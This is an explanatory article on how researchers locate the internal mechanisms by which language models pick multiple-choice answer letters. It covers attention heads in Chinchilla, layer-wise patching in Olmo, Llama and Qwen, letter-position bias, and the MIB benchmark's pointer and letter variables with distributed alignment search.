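They tested the idea on the correct letter heads by splitting every query and key into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average. The dot product then has four parts:

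q · k = (average q · average k) + (deviation of q · average k) + (average q · deviation of k) + (deviation of q · deviation of k)

Only the last part distinguished the correct letter from the others, so the head needs a query that changes with the answer. If the keys alone marked the correct letter, the average query would be enough to identify it, and the third part would be larger for that letter.

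The values come instead from many MLPs, mostly after layer 15, which strengthen the identity of each letter at its position in the list, whether or not the letter is correct. The researchers call them "symbol binding MLPs", but these MLPs can't link a letter to its option text, because the text comes after the letter. The link forms when, for example, the query for the third option matches the key of the third letter.

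### What the queries and keys encode

To find out what a query contains, the team collected queries at the final token and keys at the four letters from 1,024 prompts. They subtracted the averages and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys, depending on the head. Three directions captured 80–90% for the values, from which the team did not subtract the average.

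Going from the 128 dimensions of a Chinchilla head to three is a large reduction, but it is expected, because four points span at most three dimensions once their average is removed. In head 62 of layer 40, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries point towards the matching clusters but are more spread out, perhaps because the model is less certain about some answers.

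The variation outside these three directions does not seem to matter for ordinary questions. The researchers reduced the source run's queries and keys to three dimensions, calculated where the heads would attend, and imposed this attention on the receiving run at the final token. The answer moved as far towards the source's letter as it did with the complete queries and keys. This patch is a more specific test than copying the heads' whole outputs, because it changes only where the heads attend, and the letter they copy comes from the receiving prompt.

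The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode "nth item in a list". If so, they should work just as well when the options have other labels. The team repeated the test with altered prompts, keeping the directions they had found for A to D:

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
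| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | One third to one half of the loss recovered |
| Numerals 1 to 4 | Chinchilla did badly even without a patch, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The result for random letters only partly supports the guess. Some of what the three dimensions encode carries over to new letters, and the rest is specific to A, B, C and D. With random letters, the key at the second label still points in nearly the same direction as the usual key for B, but its deviation from the average is smaller, and with numerals it is smaller still.

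Smaller deviations can greatly reduce attention to the correct letter. Suppose, for illustration, that a head attends only to the four letters, and that the correct one has a score of 4 and the others 0. The softmax then gives the correct letter 95% of the attention. If new labels halve the deviations of both the query and the key, its score drops to 1 and its share to 48%. The head would still attend most to the correct letter, but would copy a much weaker signal.

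The numeral test is harder to interpret because it changed more than the labels. Chinchilla's tokeniser would have merged a bracket and a numeral into one token, so the team changed the labels to the form "1:" and rewrote the end of the prompt. They also had to count several versions of each answer, including the number written as a word. In an informal check, the values at the numerals seemed intact but the heads barely attended to them, so the failure was in finding the label rather than copying it. Since the model itself did badly, the test doesn't show how it would find a numeral when it succeeds.

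"Position" here could mean the third label in the list, the label C, or a mixture of both. It can't mean the token's place in the whole prompt, because the source and receiving prompts have different lengths and a query for, say, the 110th token would often land on the wrong word. Training may never have required Chinchilla to separate a label from its place in the list. In an online discussion of the study, someone who had worked on it pointed out that if B always labels the second choice, training gives a model no reason to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice".

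In the blog post *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda, a co-author of the study, mentions shuffling A, B, C and D to track the letter separately from its position. Position and letter would then predict different answers, as in the scrambled salmon prompt in the previous section. The paper's list of alterations does not include this shuffle. Nanda says that the heads "kind of" track the nth item but that the details are messy.

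### Content gatherers

A correct letter head can attend to the right letter only if its query already specifies that letter, so the next step is to find what determines the query. When single components were patched, head 18 in layer 24 stood out because it had a small direct effect on the letters but a very large total effect, so it seemed to work through other heads.

To test this, Lieberum and colleagues used *path patching*, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves everything else alone. If x is the input to a correct letter head and A is the output of an earlier head, the altered input is:

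x − A(receiving prompt) + A(source prompt)

They made this change at the final token, for each earlier component in turn, and measured whether the correct letter head shifted its attention to the source prompt's correct letter. Head 18 in layer 24 had the largest and most consistent effect. This head and two others with strong effects, in layers 19 and 26, attend from the final token to the last tokens of the correct option's text. The team calls these three heads *content gatherers*. Sometimes they divide their attention between two options, as if the model were uncertain. Three more heads with strong effects attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt, and may clean up or amplify what the content gatherers have written.

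The source and receiving prompts ask unrelated questions, so if head 18 carried over only the idea of a socialist revolution, nothing in its output would direct a correct letter head to C. Its output must therefore include something like "third" or "C", even though the head reads it from the end of the option text. The output may also include the content of the answer, as the name of these heads suggests, but patching into an unrelated prompt can't show whether it does.

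This places a signal about position or letter at the final token by about layer 24 of 80, well before the strongest correct letter head in layer 40. It is still unclear what directs the content gatherers to a particular option. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the query of a content gatherer contains a compressed version of the question and that the end of each option contains a summary of its text, so the head only has to match the two. They did not test this or explain how the summary would form. If they are right, Chinchilla selects an answer through the content gatherers' attention, but the knowledge needed for the match would come from earlier layers.

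The study did not locate that knowledge. When the team analysed the questions about word fragments, they found largely the same components, including the same correct letter heads. Matching "concent" to an identical option requires no knowledge of sociology, so these components can't be specific to recalling facts. They seem to do the same job whether the model remembers the answer or copies it from the question. The team reported this overlap but did not publish the detailed results.

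### Caveats and later criticism

The researchers note that in patching generally, other components may compensate for a patch, and only features that vary between the prompts can show an effect. Adding noise could reveal the effects of other features, but might push the model into states that no normal prompt produces. Because the researchers always copied working activations into a run with a different answer, they expect to find only a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components that separates its earlier part from its later part. They studied these heads only on multiple-choice questions, and the same heads may do other things in ordinary text.

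Others have since criticised the study's scope and cost. Wiegreffe and colleagues object that it covers only one benchmark and one closed model, and that the behaviour does not fully hold for letters other than A to D. Their own experiments use open models, so others can check the results.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the Chinchilla study as an example of a research programme with little to show for the effort. It says that the analysis took months, which is fair, and Nanda himself calls the work a "many month manual slog". It also says that the components' performance declined when the format changed "just slightly", which is too broad. Performance didn't change significantly with new separators or without the introduction, but it did with new labels, and with numerals the whole model did badly. These results are still evidence that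 the explanation of the heads is incomplete.

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, regard the content gatherers as the closest precedent for the "decision heads" they found in newer models. They point out that the Chinchilla study analyzed the content gatherers only in a preliminary way and never worked out how their queries form. The study therefore doesn't explain how the model picks one option over the others.

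## Moving the correct answer to another position: Olmo, Llama and Qwen

Wiegreffe and colleagues (ICLR 2025) patched between reordered versions of the same question, whereas the Chinchilla team patched between unrelated questions. Outsiders can't examine Chinchilla, but Wiegreffe and colleagues used open models: Olmo 7B Instruct (July 2024 version), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct.

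### One question in four orders

The team used 105 test questions from the colour task and sampled 1,000 each from MMLU and HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Every question has four versions, each with the correct option in a different position. In the salmon example, "pink" would be A in one version and B, C or D in the others. The team also varied the labels, using A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X or 1/2/3/4, and in some tests the random letters O/E/B/P.

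For each set of labels, they averaged a model's accuracy over the four positions of the correct answer. A model that always answers A is right only when the correct option comes first, so it scores 25%. They then judged each model by its worst set of labels, which excludes models that can only handle A to D.

Most of the prompts begin with three worked examples whose answers are the first, second and third labels, so the fourth label is never correct in the examples. This could make a model slightly less likely to answer D, and researchers would not notice the effect if they always put the correct option in the same place.

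For each pair of versions that the model answered correctly, the team patched the final token's state one layer at a time and recorded the scores of all four letters.

### The layers where the letter changes

Olmo has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. On the colour task, patching at layers 22 and 23 had small effects, but patching at layer 24 switched the answer to the source prompt's letter. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, which requires common sense as well as copying. Later layers can still attend to the receiving prompt's options, but they do not restore that prompt's original answer.

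The first version of the paper, from 2024, used older models and only two options per question. For unfamiliar labels, it replaced A and B with C and D. The table combines the two versions:

| Model | Layers | Where patching changes the letter (labels A, B, ...) | Where unfamiliar letters take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B Instruct | 32 | 24, with small effects at 22–23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | plotted, no layer named | no late switch reported |
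| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 28 | plotted, no layer named | 23 |
| Olmo 7B SFT (first version) | 32 | 21 | 30 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (first version) | 40 | gradually, 15–21 | no late switch |

Wiegreffe and colleagues note that key layers differ even between models of similar size, so layer numbers don't carry over from one model to another. In Llama 2, patches became more effective gradually, over about six layers. In the first version of their abstract, they attributed the choice of letter to "a single middle layer", but they changed this to "a few middle layers" in the published version.

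The team then patched the attention and MLP outputs separately. In Olmo, the attention output at layer 24 accounted for most of the effect, and patching attention outputs before layer 22 had no effect. When they patched one head at a time, they found that a single head was responsible for the effect at layer 24. The MLPs mattered much less, although they have about twice as many parameters as attention (135 million per layer against 67 million). This makes sense because only attention can bring information about the options to the final token.

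Like any late component, though, this head could simply be passing on a choice that the model made at an earlier token.

### Vocabulary projection

Patching can show that a state determines the letter, but not whether the letter is already there in a form the model could output. To find out, Wiegreffe and colleagues used *vocabulary projection*, also known as the logit lens. It treats the state after an intermediate layer as if it were the state after the last one:

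projected logits = W × normalised state after the layer

W is the same matrix as in the Chinchilla team's formula for direct effects. The method needs only one prompt, and researchers can also apply it to the output of a single head or MLP.

In Olmo on HellaSwag, attention outputs at layers 26, 27 and 29 were mainly responsible for widening the projected gap between the correct letter and the others. The MLP at layer 29 also had a large effect, but it raised all four letters about equally. In each layer, one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably to any letter, and some of these favoured particular letters.

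Patching therefore identifies layer 24, while projection identifies layers 26 to 29. A likely explanation is that the head at layer 24 writes a signal that later heads convert into a letter. The order of the layers is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Chinchilla has a similar sequence, in which content gatherers supply the signal that correct letter heads use.

The first version of the paper compared the letter task with one in which the model answers with the colour itself. In Olmo 7B SFT, the colour first had a noticeable projected probability at layer 22 and the letter at layer 23. The colour was mostly settled by then, but the model did not clearly prefer one letter until about layer 30. Producing a letter seems to take extra processing even when the question is trivial.

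The worked examples affect these late layers too. In layers 29 to 31, they raise the logits of all the letters, and raise the predicted letter's logit so much that that letter gets nearly all the probability. This does not happen without examples, although accuracy is similar. If a researcher measures a patch's effect by probability, the same patch could therefore seem to have a larger effect in a prompt with examples.

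Vocabulary projection doesn't intervene in the model, so it can't show that a signal affects the answer. It can also miss information that the model stores in another form, so a negative result in an early layer is uninformative.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that partly addresses the second problem. Before projecting a layer's state, it applies a linear transformation and adds a constant vector, both trained for that layer to make the result match the model's final prediction.

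With this method, they found that on MMLU, the open model Pythia 6.9B ranks A, B, C and D as its top predictions within roughly the first half of its layers. It then switches between them, with some preference for A in the middle layers. To check the first stage, they copied states from a prompt about whether a text was positive or negative into an MMLU prompt. After an early patch, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but after a late one it answered "positive" or "negative". This test shows when the model has narrowed its predictions to a set of possible answers, which may be well before it selects one.

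### Unfamiliar labels

With Q/Z/R/X or O/E/B/P as labels, Olmo and Qwen first give some probability to A, B, C and D, which aren't options in the prompt. They then switch abruptly to the correct label, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. Patching results in Olmo are consistent with this, since copying a state from a prompt with unfamiliar letters clearly promotes the new letter only from layer 29, five layers later than with A to D. When the labels are numerals, the projected scores of A to D stay negligible.

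Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested relabelling, by patching from a prompt labelled A/B/C/D into one labelled 1/2/3/4 with the correct option in the same position. The key layer was again 29 instead of 24. They suggest in a footnote that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the label at that position.

The suggestion is consistent with a chain from text to position to letter. Suppose the correct option is third in both prompts. If the state at layer 24 holds "third", copying it into the numeral prompt changes nothing, since the answer there is already the third label. If the state at layer 29 holds "C", copying it makes the model output C. A site that held only the option text could not explain the results, because reordering would then have had no effect at layer 24.

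Alternatively, layer 24 might hold a default letter, such as C, which later layers convert into whichever label is third in the prompt. That would explain why A to D appear before the unfamiliar letters in Olmo. It fits the results with numerals less well, because A to D never appear there, although projection could miss a default letter stored in another form. Both accounts predict the same output in all of these experiments, since C is always the third letter in a list from A to D.

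### Why the same layer appears on different tasks

Layer 24 plays a role in both datasets, but reordering the answer choices cannot show that Olmo works out the answers there, because a component that recalls facts about the subject will probably do much the same thing in both versions of a question.

The agreement suggests that both tasks lead to a shared step in which the model selects a letter. On the colour task the model can find the correct option by matching words, while on HellaSwag it has to determine which continuation is plausible. Once it has identified an option, such as the third, selecting the corresponding letter works the same way in both tasks. Wiegreffe and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, that the same mechanisms promote the answer letters however hard the task is.

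The first version of their paper contains further evidence for this. They divided Olmo 7B SFT's HellaSwag answers by the letter the model chose and by whether it was correct. The pattern over the layers, in both projection and patching, depended on the letter and hardly at all on correctness. If these late layers carried the knowledge needed to answer correctly, the patterns for right and wrong answers would probably differ.

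A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, reports a similar result for the Llama 3 family. The post compares prompts that put the question before the options with prompts that put it after them. In each of three models, the same heads had the largest direct effects on the correct letter in both formats, and they ranked in the same order. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct correctly answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first.

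When the options come before the question, their tokens can't contain information about which one answers it, yet the same heads write the answer letter. The author concludes that a "correct" mark at the end of an option can't be the model's only mechanism. But the author acknowledges that direct effects mostly identify the heads that write the letter, and these could be the same even if the model found the answer differently in the two formats.

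Patching only the final token also can't show whether the model chose its answer at an earlier token. Wong and colleagues report that the position of the winning option can already be decoded right after the last option, before the final token. Layer 24 in Olmo may be where that choice reaches the final token.

In an experiment on a different kind of task, *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct either at the keywords of an instruction or at the last token of the prompt. Patching the last token had almost no effect in early layers, and even at its peak it changed the output less often than patching the keywords. A researcher who swept the layers at only the last token would have placed the instruction's influence too late in the network and underestimated it.

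### Letter preferences before any patch

Reordering also changes many models' answers without any patch, because they favour certain letters or positions. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured this by asking each question several times, shifting the options round by one place each time until every option had stood in every position. They counted a question as flipped if the model did not choose the same option text each time. The models answered directly, without reasoning first:

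| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU questions flipped | ARC accuracy | ARC questions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |

The Llama model is the one Wiegreffe's team patched, but it was run here at reduced numerical precision. Its answers to more than half of the MMLU questions changed when the options were reordered, so it can have answered at most 45% correctly in every order, even though its accuracy was 59%.

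Patching requires the model to answer both prompts correctly, so the questions that remain are those on which option order affects it least. A circuit found on these questions might not describe what happens when the model gives two options similar probabilities, which is when a bias toward one letter is most likely to decide the answer.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports the same connection between flips and hesitation in a much larger sample of 41 models and 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped less often (rank correlation −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Wiegreffe and colleagues found small gaps between the letters' logits inside an Olmo base model on the harder datasets, even when it answered correctly. If the gap is 0.5, a preference that adds 1 to the wrong letter's logit changes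 the answer.

Overall letter counts don't reveal how often this happens. Ok and colleagues prove that, when every option appears equally often in every position:

unevenness of all letter choices = flip rate × unevenness of the letters chosen on flipped questions

Both measures of unevenness are standard deviations across the letters. The product is 2 percentage points for a model that flips on 40% of questions with an unevenness of 5 points, and also for one that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 20 points. The first model would lose many more pairs in a patching study.

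A model can also flip on individual questions even when its accuracy is the same for every position of the correct answer. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering MMLU questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but Llama still flipped on 53% of questions. A researcher choosing prompts for patching therefore has to check each question in each order.

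One way to correct the scores for these biases is to estimate how much the model favours each letter and divide that out. Another is to ask the question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiply the two probabilities of each option text. According to Ok and colleagues, both methods roughly halve how much accuracy depends on which letter is correct. The second also removes about a third of the flips, partly by producing the same wrong answer each time. Neither changes the activations that a patch copies, so a patching study has to address the bias through its choice of prompts.

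### Averaging over positions and directions

A hypothetical example shows how a letter preference can distort a patch. Suppose a model's evidence for the correct option adds 3 to that option's lead over its rival, and the model also favours A over D by 2 on every question. Suppose also that the patched site carries half of the difference between the two runs.

| Run | Logit of A minus logit of D | Answer |
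|---|---|---|
| A correct, no patch | 3 + 2 = 5 | A |
| D correct, no patch | −3 + 2 = −1 | D |
| Source D, receiving prompt A | 5 − 3 = 2 | A (unchanged) |
| Source A, receiving prompt D | −1 + 3 = 2 | A (flipped) |

The patch moves the logits by the same amount in both directions, but it flips the answer in only one. In a sweep over layers, a patch would flip the answer to A once it transferred more than one sixth of the difference between the runs, but it would have to transfer more than five sixths to flip the answer to D. A study that patched in only one direction and counted flips could therefore place the key layer too early or too late.

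Averaging the two directions removes the preference. Without a patch, the logit of the source's correct letter minus that of the receiving prompt's is −5 in one direction and −1 in the other, an average of −3. The half-strength patch changes these to −2 and +2, which average 0. A patch that transferred everything would give +1 and +5, an average of +3, so the half-strength average is exactly halfway between no effect and a complete one.

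With four positions, there are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of source and receiving prompt. Each letter is the source's answer in three of them and the receiving prompt's answer in another three, so a constant preference for any letter cancels out.

Real models can also behave similarly in both directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched 160 pairs of prompts about short-term and long-term choices. The same five layers contributed most in each direction, and the log probability of the clean answer never differed by more than 0.15 between directions at any of the 36 layers. This agreement is a reason to trust those results, but another model or task may have stronger preferences.

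Averaging works less well when a model's preference for a letter isn't a constant addition. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, has a fairly strong preference for A at layer 20, which Wiegreffe and colleagues think may come from how common the token is in text. From layer 22 onwards, it treats the letters much more alike. An average can also hide heads that affect only one letter. If a head has an effect only when the source's answer is B, it contributes to 3 of the 12 combinations, and its average effect is a quarter of its effect in those 3. Researchers should therefore also report the results for each letter. In Olmo, these were similar for different correct letters.

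Some exam questions shouldn't be reordered. Hanna and Feng found 78 questions with options such as "all of the above" in their sample of 1,140 from MMLU. Such an option was correct in 41 of the 78, and it was D in 37 of those 41. Moving "all of the above" to first place makes the wording false, and "both A and B" would refer to different texts after a reordering. Patching between such versions would mix a change of meaning with the change of position.

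Averaging over the four positions also can't separate a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models on questions about teaching, had the same problem, although it didn't use patching. It swapped the correct answer with the option in each of the other positions and found that some models avoided D, but it couldn't determine whether they avoided the letter or the position. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of internal features in multiple-choice answering, permutes both the letters and the order of the answers. Each letter can then appear in any position, so its effect doesn't have to coincide with the position's.

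## Changing position and letters independently: the MIB benchmark

MIB, the benchmark that supplies the salmon prompt, changes letters and positions separately and together. It has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the components a model needs for a task. In the causal variable track, the method has to find where the activations hold one step of a proposed computation, such as the position of the correct option.

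### The altered prompts

MIB splits its 260 colour questions into 110 for training, 50 for validation and two test sets of 50, one of them private. Each question has nine altered versions. The table shows the main kinds, with the example for the combined change adapted from the others:

| Change | Salmon example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Salmon meat is pink: A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C |
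| Random letters | Salmon meat is pink: E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L |
| Numbers | Salmon meat is pink: 1 gray, 2 black, 3 white, 4 pink | 4 |
| Reordering and random letters | Salmon meat is pink: E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F |
| Colour | Salmon meat is yellow: A gray, B black, C white, D yellow | D |
| Noun | A banana is pink: A gray, B black, C white, D pink | D |
| Noun and colour | A banana is yellow: A gray, B black, C white, D yellow | D |

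The colour change alters the correct text but leaves the letter at D, so it can't help to locate a position or a letter.

The science questions in ARC don't share a template, so they have only four altered versions, all of which change the order or the labels. But ARC has far more questions, with 1,188 in each test set of its easier half, ARC Easy.

### A model with two variables

The causal variable track begins with a hypothesis written as a small program. For multiple choice, the program has two steps:

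1. pointer = the position of the correct option
2. letter = the label at that position in the prompt

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, calls these variables the ordering of the answer and the answer token. The program doesn't include the step of working out that pink is correct, so even a perfect match between the program and a language model wouldn't show where in the model that step happens.

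An *interchange intervention* tests a variable by making the same change in the program and in the language model. Take the original salmon prompt as the receiving prompt and the combined change as the source, so that "pink" is third and its letter is F. A test of the pointer has three steps:

1. In the program, replace the pointer's value, "fourth", with the source's value, "third". The program looks up the third label in the receiving prompt and outputs C.
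2. In the language model, copy the activations that are supposed to hold the pointer from the source run into the receiving run.
3. Count a success if the language model also outputs C.

If the researcher tests the letter instead, the program outputs F. A patch with no effect leaves the answer at D. Reordering and relabelling together therefore give each variable its own predicted output, which neither does alone.

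*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the language model's output matches the program's:

accuracy = matching outputs / pairs tested

The score depends on the mix of source prompts. For three kinds of source prompt, the next table gives the output predicted from the pointer. It also gives what the model would output if the patched site held the pointer, the letter or nothing relevant. Outputs that match the prediction are in bold.

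| Source prompt | Pointer's prediction | Site holds the pointer | Site holds the letter | Site holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | C | **C** | **C** | D |
| Random letters | D | **D** | L | **D** |
| Both changes | C | **C** | F | D |
| Score, equal weights | | 100% | 33% | 33% |

Arad and colleagues average scores over counterfactual datasets. A site with no information about the answer would score 33% as a pointer, because patching in a pointer from a relabelled prompt should change nothing. A pointer score of 45% may therefore be only slightly better than no effect. When sites are scored for the letter instead, a site that holds neither variable scores 0% and a site that holds the pointer scores 33%. Scores on the combined change alone would be easier to interpret.

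### Distributed alignment search

The simplest patch copies the whole residual stream at one token, which MIB calls the full vector. This includes information unrelated to the pointer, so if a layer holds both the pointer and the letter, a full-vector patch can't move one without the other.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a part of the vector that holds only the variable of interest. A model need not store a position in one number, or *neuron*. It may spread the position over many neurons that also encode other things. DAS therefore learns a set of directions in the activation space and copies only the source's values along those directions:

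patched state = receiving state + Rᵀ(R × source state − R × receiving state)

The rows of the matrix R are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a state by R gives its values along them, and multiplying by Rᵀ (R with its rows and columns exchanged) turns the difference back into a change to the original vector. The part of the vector at right angles to the chosen directions stays as it was in the receiving run.

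A made-up state with two neurons shows why this can work when copying a neuron fails. Suppose the position is the sum of the two neurons, and their difference encodes something unrelated. (DAS would also scale these directions to length 1, which makes no difference here.)

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Position (sum) | Unrelated feature (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
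| Source run | 4 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Copy neuron 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Copy neuron 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy the sum only | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Copying neuron 1 would change the position to fifth, which doesn't exist in a list of four options. Copying the sum changes the position to third and preserves the unrelated feature.

DAS finds the directions by training, starting from arbitrary ones. It patches along them, compares the language model's output with the program's prediction, and adjusts R to bring the two closer. The language model's weights stay fixed. Because DAS is trained to match the program's prediction, success on the training pairs is weak evidence that it has found the right directions, so they need to be tested on new questions.

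MIB also includes DBM, which learns a mask to select a subset of features. The features can be neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to describe each activation with a small number of active features.

### Results on colours and science questions

Arad and colleagues give the scores below for the colour task. Each score is the mean over layers and counterfactual datasets, with the best layer's score in brackets. The last row gives Mueller and colleagues' DAS results on ARC Easy.

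| Method | Gemma-2 2B letter | Gemma-2 2B pointer | Llama-3.1 8B letter | Llama-3.1 8B pointer | Qwen-2.5 0.5B letter | Qwen-2.5 0.5B pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 86 (95) | 78 (100) |
| DBM on neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 46 (94) | 60 (99) |
| DBM on principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 22 (76) | 54 (100) |
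| DBM on autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | – | – |
| Full vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (99) | 49 (99) |
| DAS, ARC Easy | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | – | – |

Patching the full vector at the final token after the last layer always copies the source prompt's answer, so the full vector's near-perfect best-layer scores for the letter are expected. This makes the best-layer score for the letter a poor way to compare methods. In Gemma and Qwen, the full vector even beats DAS on this score.

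The pointer has no such guarantee. Copying the full vector after the last layer makes the model output the source's letter, which is F on the combined change, while the expected answer for the pointer is C. Qwen's full-vector score of 99 for the pointer is therefore the most convincing result in the table. At some layer, copying the full vector transfers the answer's position but not its letter, and this patch has no trained part that could have learned the pointer.

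In Gemma and Llama, the full vector's best scores for the pointer are 77 and 68, while DAS reaches 93 and 91. A plausible reason is that the layers with a usable pointer already contain some information about the letter, which DAS can avoid patching. The models may also reach the letter stage at different layers on different questions, so that no single layer suits every question. The autoencoder features isolated the pointer even less well than the full vector, with a best score of 65 in both models.

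DAS gets similar results on ARC Easy and the colour task, especially for the pointer, where the mean falls by only 1 point in Gemma and 3 in Llama. This is consistent with both tasks ending in the same steps, as the results from Olmo's layers also suggested. The ARC results also come from many more questions. A colour test set has 50, so each question changes the score on any one counterfactual by 2 percentage points, and choosing the best of 24 or more layers favours scores that are high by chance.

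The combined change still leaves one ambiguity from the Olmo experiments. The site could hold a default letter C, which later layers convert to whatever label comes third. Scrambling the letters A to D could identify a model that outputs the default letter directly. If later layers always converted the default letter correctly, it would have the same effects as a pointer, and the difference would matter little for predicting the model's answers.

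### Layers and tokens

A mean over layers doesn't show where a variable appears. At the final token, a patch before the first layer has no effect, because the token is the same colon in both prompts. If the two-step program is right, patching the pointer should work best in some middle layers, after the model has moved it to the colon, and patching the letter should work best in later ones. For DAS on the colour task, the best pointer scores are 14 to 22 points above the mean, which is consistent with the pointer being available in only some layers.

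Patching the option tokens needs more care. MIB lets a submission include a script that chooses a different token for each prompt, which is useful when reordering has moved the correct option. There is such a script in mib-bench's *mib-causalvariable-example*, an example submission for what its folder name calls the "answer pointer". But suppose the script selects the label of the correct option, and the researcher copies the early-layer state of F in the source over D in the receiving prompt. The receiving list then effectively reads A gray, B black, C white, F pink. The model answers F, which counts as a success for the letter variable.

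The model had not stored an answer at that token in the early layer. The patch changed a label, and the script determined which one. A heatmap of the results could then show the letter at the option in early layers and at the final token in later layers, as if the answer had moved between them. The later part of that pattern is evidence about the model's choice, but the early part results from how the researcher selected the token.

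### More powerful methods

The competition's causal variable track received entries from one team, which extended DAS in two ways. The simpler version passes the features through a *tanh* function, which squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network during training:

h = GeLU(W₁ × features)

new features = tanh(W₂ × h)

GeLU is another simple non-linear function, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. Together they let the method combine features in ways that choosing straight directions can't.

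The gains over DAS are small on the colour task, although Arad and colleagues describe the gains across tasks as significant. The version with a network raised the mean pointer score from 77 to 81 in Llama and from 78 to 81 in Qwen. It raised the letter score by 1 point in Llama and 3 in Qwen. The simpler version matched DAS on Qwen's pointer and scored 4 points higher on Qwen's letter. The team submitted no colour-task results for Gemma. With so few questions, these differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

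A higher score might not be an improvement. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one that the model doesn't contain. The extra network could compute the pointer from other information in the activations and then produce the predicted answer. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to rule this out. DAS is less flexible, but it also trains on the desired outputs, so a milder version of the worry applies.

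### The carry variable

One control is to test the same patch on different counterfactuals. For example, Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that represents the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The variable appeared to be localised under one set of counterfactuals, but the same alignment failed when the source prompts were random sums.

For example, suppose the receiving prompt is 22 + 15 = 37, which has no carry. If the patch adds a carry, the answer should become 47.

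| Source prompt | Carry in the source | Prediction if the site holds the carry | Prediction if the site holds the tens digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 15 = 42 | 1 | 47 | 47 |
| 68 + 27 = 95 | 1 | 47 | 97 |
| 41 + 32 = 73 | 0 | 37 | 77 |

With only the first kind of source, a site that holds the tens digit gives the same results as one that holds the carry, so a trained method could find the tens digit instead of the carry and still score 100%. The two sites give different results when the sources are random sums.

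Reordering has the same weakness in multiple choice. A researcher who trained DAS to find the pointer with reordered prompts alone could end up with directions that hold the letter, because patching either one produces C. Patching those directions with the combined change would then produce F, revealing the mistake. Results on this sort of test have been better for the pointer than for the carry. In Llama, DAS averages 54 for the carry, with 65 at the best layer. In Gemma it averages 31, only 2 points above the full vector.

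A patch can also fail under random sources even if it carries the right variable. Random sums change many things at once, so any irrelevant information in the patch can disturb the answer. Repeated wrong answers of 97 and 77 would suggest that the patch carries the tens digit, while scattered errors would suggest that irrelevant information disturbed the answer.

### Questions the model gets wrong

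New labels make the colour task much harder for the smaller models, as the earlier accuracy table for the altered prompts shows. The effect is worse on ARC Easy, where Qwen's accuracy falls from 73% with the original letters to 26% with random ones, about what it would get by guessing.

MIB avoids some of the problem by using only model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, which excludes Qwen from ARC Easy. But the rule is based on accuracy on the original prompts, so Qwen and Gemma qualify for the colour task despite their low accuracy with random letters.

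The usual remedy is to discard every pair in which the model gets either prompt wrong. The benchmark appears to score only the remaining pairs, since Qwen's full-vector score for the letter is 99. Without this filtering, a patch after the last layer would copy a wrong letter from about half of the relabelled prompts, and the score would be much lower.

Discarding these pairs does not remove lucky guesses. Suppose a model handles the new letters reliably on a share k of the questions and picks evenly among the four listed letters on the others. Then:

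accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

| Model and task, with random letters | Accuracy | Reliable share k | Lucky guesses among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, colours | 90% | 87% | 4% |
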